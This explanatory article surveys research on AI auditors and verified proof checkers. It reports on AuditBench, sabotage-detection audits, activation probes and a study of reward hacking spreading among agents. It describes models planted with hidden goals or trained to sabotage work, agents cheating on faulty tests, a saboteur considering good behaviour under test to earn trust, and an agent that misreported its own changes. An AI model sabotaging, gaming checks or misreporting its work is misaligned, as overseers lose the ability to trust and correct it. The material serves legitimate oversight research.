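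Developers can measure the correlation between their own auditors' errors by planting known faults. If two auditors each miss 10% of 300 planted faults, they will both miss about three if their errors are independent and about 16 if the correlation is 0.5, a difference large enough to detect. But developers can only plant faults they can think of, so the test may leave out the blind spots that people and models share.

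## When can an AI auditor's verdict on another AI be accepted?

An AI auditor's report of a fault can be accepted without trusting the auditor if an external check confirms the fault, as with bugs in ordinary software. Accepting a report of no faults requires trusting that the auditor was skilled enough to find any, looked hard enough and reported honestly what it found.

### Which verdicts can people confirm?

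A faulty test is one of the easier faults to confirm. If an auditor reports that a test rejects correct work, a developer can check by running the test on a correct solution. Cheating is also fairly easy to confirm if there is a record of what the model did. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search its logs of AI agents' work for cheating. People then checked each successful cheat that CAISI reported. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating, in all of its capability evaluations.

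A harmful action can be harder to reproduce, because a model may respond differently each time. If a model wrongly deletes a file in one run out of 200, a developer who repeats the task 20 times has about a 10% chance of seeing the deletion. A complete log of the original run solves this problem if the auditor could not have altered the log.

The log may not show whether the model deleted the file as sabotage or by mistake. Even a confession doesn't settle which it was. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried to make models more honest by adjusting their internal activity, and the adjusted models often admitted to misalignment they did not have.

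The claim that a model has no hidden aim is the hardest to confirm, because it covers every situation the model might encounter. An auditor can list the situations it tested, but a reader still has to trust that it chose them well and reported all the results.

### How a certificate works

In some fields, people can check a claim that something does not exist. Security engineers often turn a question such as "can an attacker reach this server?" into a logical formula that some combination of values satisfies only if an attack exists. A program called a solver searches for such a combination. Anyone can test a combination it finds, but if it returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such combination exists, there is nothing to test.

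A certificate is a record of the solver's reasoning that lets a simpler program check this second answer without repeating the search. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with two statements, x and y, each either true or false, and four conditions:

1. x is true or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

No combination meets all four. The certificate adds two lines, each with the numbers of the earlier lines it relies on:

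5. x is true (from 1 and 2).
6. Contradiction (from 5, 3 and 4).

To check line 5, the checker assumes that x is false. Condition 1 then requires y to be true, but condition 2 requires y to be false, so x must be true. To check line 6, the checker starts with x true. Condition 3 then requires y to be true, but condition 4 requires y to be false.

Trying all four combinations would be just as quick for two statements, but 300 statements have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the solver has to search cleverly and may make mistakes. The checker only has to follow the numbers on each line, even if there are millions of lines. It can therefore be small enough for someone to prove correct, and a mistake in the certificate can only make the check fail.

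### Verified checkers written by AI

Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, used certificates to check the work of AI agents without trusting the agents. The agents, nearly all running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the project's code and proofs, and no person reviewed either.

The project's main target was Verus, a tool that verifies programs written in Rust. Verus turns claims about a program into formulas and accepts the program if a solver called z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every formula. Anyone who relies on Verus therefore also relies on z3, in which researchers have found dozens of soundness bugs. An AI agent that earns a reward when Verus accepts its program has a reason to look for more of these bugs.

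The agents modified z3 to write a certificate with each of these answers. For most types of certificate, they wrote two checkers, one in the proof assistant Isabelle and a faster one in Rust. They proved that each checker accepts a certificate only if the answer is right. Separate agents wrote the two checkers, although those writing the Rust checker could read the Isabelle one.

A person reviewed each specification to check whether it matched what the project needed, and other agents searched it for counterexamples. Philipp's tools then froze the specification, so that the agents writing programs to meet it couldn't make their task easier by weakening it. An agent's evidence about its own work did not count, so a separate agent reran every test from the beginning. Each result came with a trust manifest, which lists everything a user still has to trust, such as the Isabelle kernel, the compilers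 and some of the programs that read input files.

All 3,726 of z3's answers passed. Checking them took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as the original verification. But all 20 programs came from Philipp's own project, so the result doesn't show how often z3's answers would pass on other people's code. About 95% of the answers came from verifying the three Rust checkers themselves. Checking those answers is still useful, because users of the checkers no longer have to trust z3.

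A valid certificate also doesn't guarantee that the solver received the right formula. Philipp knows of three bugs in an earlier stage of Verus that can make it accept a false claim about a program. In those cases z3 answers correctly, but the formula doesn't match the program.

### What the project found

Philipp's agents found soundness defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. One of the checkers, drat-trim, read numbers with a leading zero as base eight, so it read −010 as −8. As a result, it treated a formula that required statement 8 to be true and statement 10 to be false as requiring statement 8 to be both true and false, and it accepted a one-line proof that the formula was contradictory.

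A solver called Sundance produced a valid proof for the wrong problem. In Philipp's example, the input first assumes that x is 1, then withdraws that assumption and assumes that x is 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and proved that x can't be both 1 and 2. One of Philipp's verified checkers accepted the proof because it was correct for the problem Sundance had passed to the checker. To catch such an error, a checker has to read the original input.

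Accepting these findings did not require trusting the agents, because Philipp sent the maintainers a tiny example with each report. Within three days, the maintainers of the solver clasp had fixed both defects that Philipp reported to them.

The project also showed that an agent's own tests can miss serious faults. Four of six rounds of review found serious faults in the rules for one stage of the translation from program to formula, though the program that checked this stage had reported full success every time. Reviewers also put 18 deliberate errors into a program that reads formulas, and the agents' tests missed 15 of them. Philipp can't tell whether the agents made honest mistakes or were trying to get past the checks.

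Finally, Philipp planted defects to find out which parts of the system would stop them.

| What had to stop the defect | Planted | Accepted before repairs | Accepted after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verified proof checker | 5 | 0 | – |
| The check on the translation into formulas | 39 | 0 | – |
| The tools that enforce the project's rules | 17 | 14 | 0 |

The translation check's result is less impressive than it looks, because 36 of its 39 defects came from its existing test suite. The failures exposed six gaps, all in the tools and procedures around the checkers. The tools were ordinary code that nobody had proved correct. After repairs, none of the same 17 defects got through, but the tools may still miss others.

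People still had to judge the specifications, which came to about 5,100 lines in their two versions, compared with about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust from the agents. The specifications could still fail to capture what people intended. For example, one requires the checker never to accept a wrong certificate but doesn't require it to accept right ones, so a checker that rejected everything would satisfy it. Philipp also warns that because one model did nearly all the work, the agents may have made the same mistakes as each other when reviewing specifications, and the separate proof systems don't protect against those.

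Philipp suggests using these checkers as graders in training, because a model could not earn a reward by exploiting a solver bug. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that AI agents attach certificates to their actions, even if nobody can examine the agents' internal workings. Both ideas require an exact definition of correct behavior. An agent might certify that a payment stayed below a limit, but it could not certify that it has no hidden aim, because nobody has defined that exactly.

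### How well do AI auditors find planted behavior?

Without certificates, researchers can measure an auditor by giving a model a known fault and seeing whether the auditor finds it. In July 2025, Anthropic tested three AI auditors this way in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Sheshadri and colleagues later built a larger set of 56 such models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model.

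| Auditor | Planted faults found |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's investigator, looking for a hidden goal | 13% of runs |
| The same investigator, with many runs pooled | 42% |
| Anthropic's agent for broad searches | 7 of 10 behaviors |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation only | 35.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, with the best tool | 58.0% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest models, average over all tools | 22.2% |
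| Treutlein and colleagues, AI auditor alone | 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| Treutlein and colleagues, AI auditor with a person | 3 of 3 saboteurs |

Anthropic's investigator agent tried to find the hidden goal of a model that researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models and to keep this secret. The agent often fixated on an early guess, so Anthropic ran many copies and had another agent combine their findings. Twenty independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 94% of the time. But someone would still have to pick out the right answer, and a theory about a model's goals can't be confirmed by a crash, as some software bugs can.

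The task was much easier when the auditor knew what to look for. Another of Anthropic's agents received a description of a behavior and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it.

#### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in copies of an open-weight Llama model, such as flattering users, inventing citations and favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of planting each behavior and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gave four versions of each. An auditor running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each version and submitted ten guesses about the planted behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

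This is a generous standard. If exactly one guess is right in each successful run, only about 6% of the guesses are right even with the best tool. Some of the other guesses could have been right, because the Llama model may have had problems of its own. The auditor was instructed to identify a planted behavior, and every model had one, so the main results don't show how often it would flag a sound model.

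The best tool had another model write many varied text openings and showed the auditor how the audited model continued them. A similar tool helped the auditor identify a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely found this by talking to the model. When the tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favoritism in 29 of 32 runs.

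Extra tools could also make the auditor worse. Petri, a program that turns short instructions into long test conversations, helped the auditor find a model's habit of agreeing with users who were wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But for a model that withheld information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 to 37. The auditor relied on Petri's summaries and explored less on its own. Overall, the auditor found 30.9% of the planted behaviors with Petri and 35.5% without.

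#### Three saboteurs

Treutlein and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They added two versions without that training and had Petri test all five, which produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs classified all five correctly within two hours. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others.

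Petri's overall report exposed only the most blatant saboteur. Petri nearly always identified sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but this evidence got lost when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other odd behavior. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts that Petri had scored as most worrying. In a real audit, a developer who read only the overall report could have approved two saboteurs even though the evidence against them was already in the files.

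Three saboteur models are too few to establish a detection rate. A method that caught only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in twenty. Two harmless models provide even less evidence about false alarms, since a method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

### Can auditors read the model's internal activity?

A model's internal activity might reveal things that conversation with it doesn't. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one model to describe this activity in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, this method revealed cases where Opus 4.6 seemed to believe it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The method also helped AI auditors investigate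 a deliberately misaligned model. But training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that every statement in them is true.

Other methods look for particular warning signs. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested whether a probe, a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity, could detect AI agents that had falsified information. With a threshold that flagged 2% of harmless turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 18.9%. Even a 2% rate could be too high for long tasks. If each of 20 turns had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, about a third of honest runs would trigger at least one. The researchers applied the probe to a different model as it processed the agents' records, so the probe might do better or worse with direct access to the agents' internal activity.

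*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to bring out hidden behavior by training a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples. The auditor doesn't have to know what triggers the behavior. The method worked in controlled tests but still needs to be compared with other auditing methods.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that it is becoming more urgent for Anthropic to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. As models do more of their thinking without writing it down, auditors who read only their outputs and written reasoning may catch less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

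### Would the auditor report what it found?

A capable auditor can skip the search and report that nothing is wrong. This is hard to detect because a careful auditor may give the same report. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company, offers some evidence on how often current models take such shortcuts. Gray Swan ran AI agents through 25 scenarios in which they could cheat on ordinary tasks. In one scenario, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

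| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose an auditor finds 90% of serious faults when it does the work, and one in ten of the models it audits has such a fault. If the auditor skipped the work in 0.8% of audits, a model with a clean report would have a 1.2% chance of a serious fault. If it skipped the work in 62.8% of audits, the chance would be 6.9%.

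Gray Swan did not test the models as auditors, so their cheating rates in audits could be very different. The calculation also assumes that the auditor skips work at random. An auditor that wanted to protect the model it was auditing could work honestly most of the time and stay silent only about the most serious faults. Its average cheating rate would then be a poor guide to its conduct in the audits that matter most.

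#### Cheating can spread

An agent's honesty can also depend on what it sees others do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could pass the faulty test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. In many of the experiments, agents could see a record of their teammates' work.

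| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats still cheated. The figures in the table come from several experiments, so small differences between them don't mean much.

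Vaid suggests that agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take it as permission, or simply because it shows them how to pass. Both probably play a part. Agents copied a cheat far more often if the record marked it as accepted, but most also copied one that the record marked as rejected. Permission matters more for auditing, because an auditor needs no example to learn how to write "no faults found". In another experiment, telling agents in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised the number of cheaters from 4 to 30 of 68.

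The agents in these experiments wrote code, and auditors may behave differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A developer should therefore test an auditor in the setting where it will work, with any earlier reports it will see. Withholding those reports would also prevent it from copying their mistakes.

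In Philipp's project, an agent told to deceive the project's checks changed some code, then said in its final report that it had created nothing. This is weak evidence about how auditors with ordinary instructions behave, but it shows why a developer should inspect the code and the logs as well as the report.

### Why use AI auditors anyway?

People auditing without AI would examine far less of a model's behavior. If the researcher in the sabotage test had tried to read all 2,100 transcripts in two hours, they would have had less than four seconds for each. Petri created the test conversations and ranked them, so the researcher had time to read the worst ones properly. In ordinary software, AI auditors have also found faults that people had missed for decades.

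Individual AI auditors are not always better than people, though. Three of four human teams found the hidden goal that Anthropic's AI investigator found in only 13% of its runs. Those teams had far more time and skill than are available for most audits, and Anthropic's pooled runs were cheaper to repeat. Treutlein and colleagues didn't test how a person would have done without Petri, so their result shows that a person improved the AI audit, but not how much the AI helped the person.

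Researchers can also measure an AI auditor more precisely than a human one, because they can test it repeatedly on the same planted fault. Each run can start without any memory of the last, but a person who has found the fault can't repeat the search without knowing the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their auditor 16 times on each of 56 models with each set of tools, or 896 times per set. Few companies could find enough expert auditors to test people on that scale.

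Such tests need many planted faults to support strong claims. To rule out a miss rate of 1% with 95% confidence, researchers would need the auditor to catch about 300 planted faults without a miss. They would also need many sound models to measure false alarms.

### When planted faults mislead

A planted fault may be much easier to find than a real one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behavior changes a small part of it that researchers can often interpret, while a fault that emerges during ordinary training may be more spread out. The saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' test also had not been trained to hide what they did. A model that deliberately did slightly worse work on safety research would be much harder to catch, because each poor result could look accidental.

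How researchers plant a fault also affects whether an auditor finds it. Averaged over all the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviors, but the easiest models had learned them from documents describing the behavior, while the hardest had learned them from examples and were trained more strongly not to confess. With the best tool, the auditor found 86.6% of the behaviors in the easiest group, but no tool raised the success rate in the hardest group by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group real faults resemble more, so a single detection rate from such a test could be far too high for real faults.

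The audited model may also recognize the audit and behave well until it ends. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' transcripts, a saboteur's written reasoning raised the possibility that a request was a test and considered refusing it to earn trust for later. The model did refuse, and only that reasoning revealed its goal in that transcript, although the auditor found open sabotage by the same model in others. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Petri's audits for cheating looked very different from real use, scoring 4.6% on their measure of realism. Giving Petri real codebases, tools and instructions to work with raised the score to 32.8% but did not significantly change how often the models cheated. That is mildly reassuring, but the more realistic audits were still fairly easy to tell from real use.

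An auditor, too, may recognize a test. If it suspects that a developer has planted a fault as a test, it might search harder than usual or report something it would otherwise have left out. The developer can reduce this risk by mixing models with planted faults into the auditor's ordinary work without saying which they are. But if planted faults leave clearer traces than real ones, a capable auditor could learn to spot them, and its record on those models would be a poor guide to its honesty on the rest.
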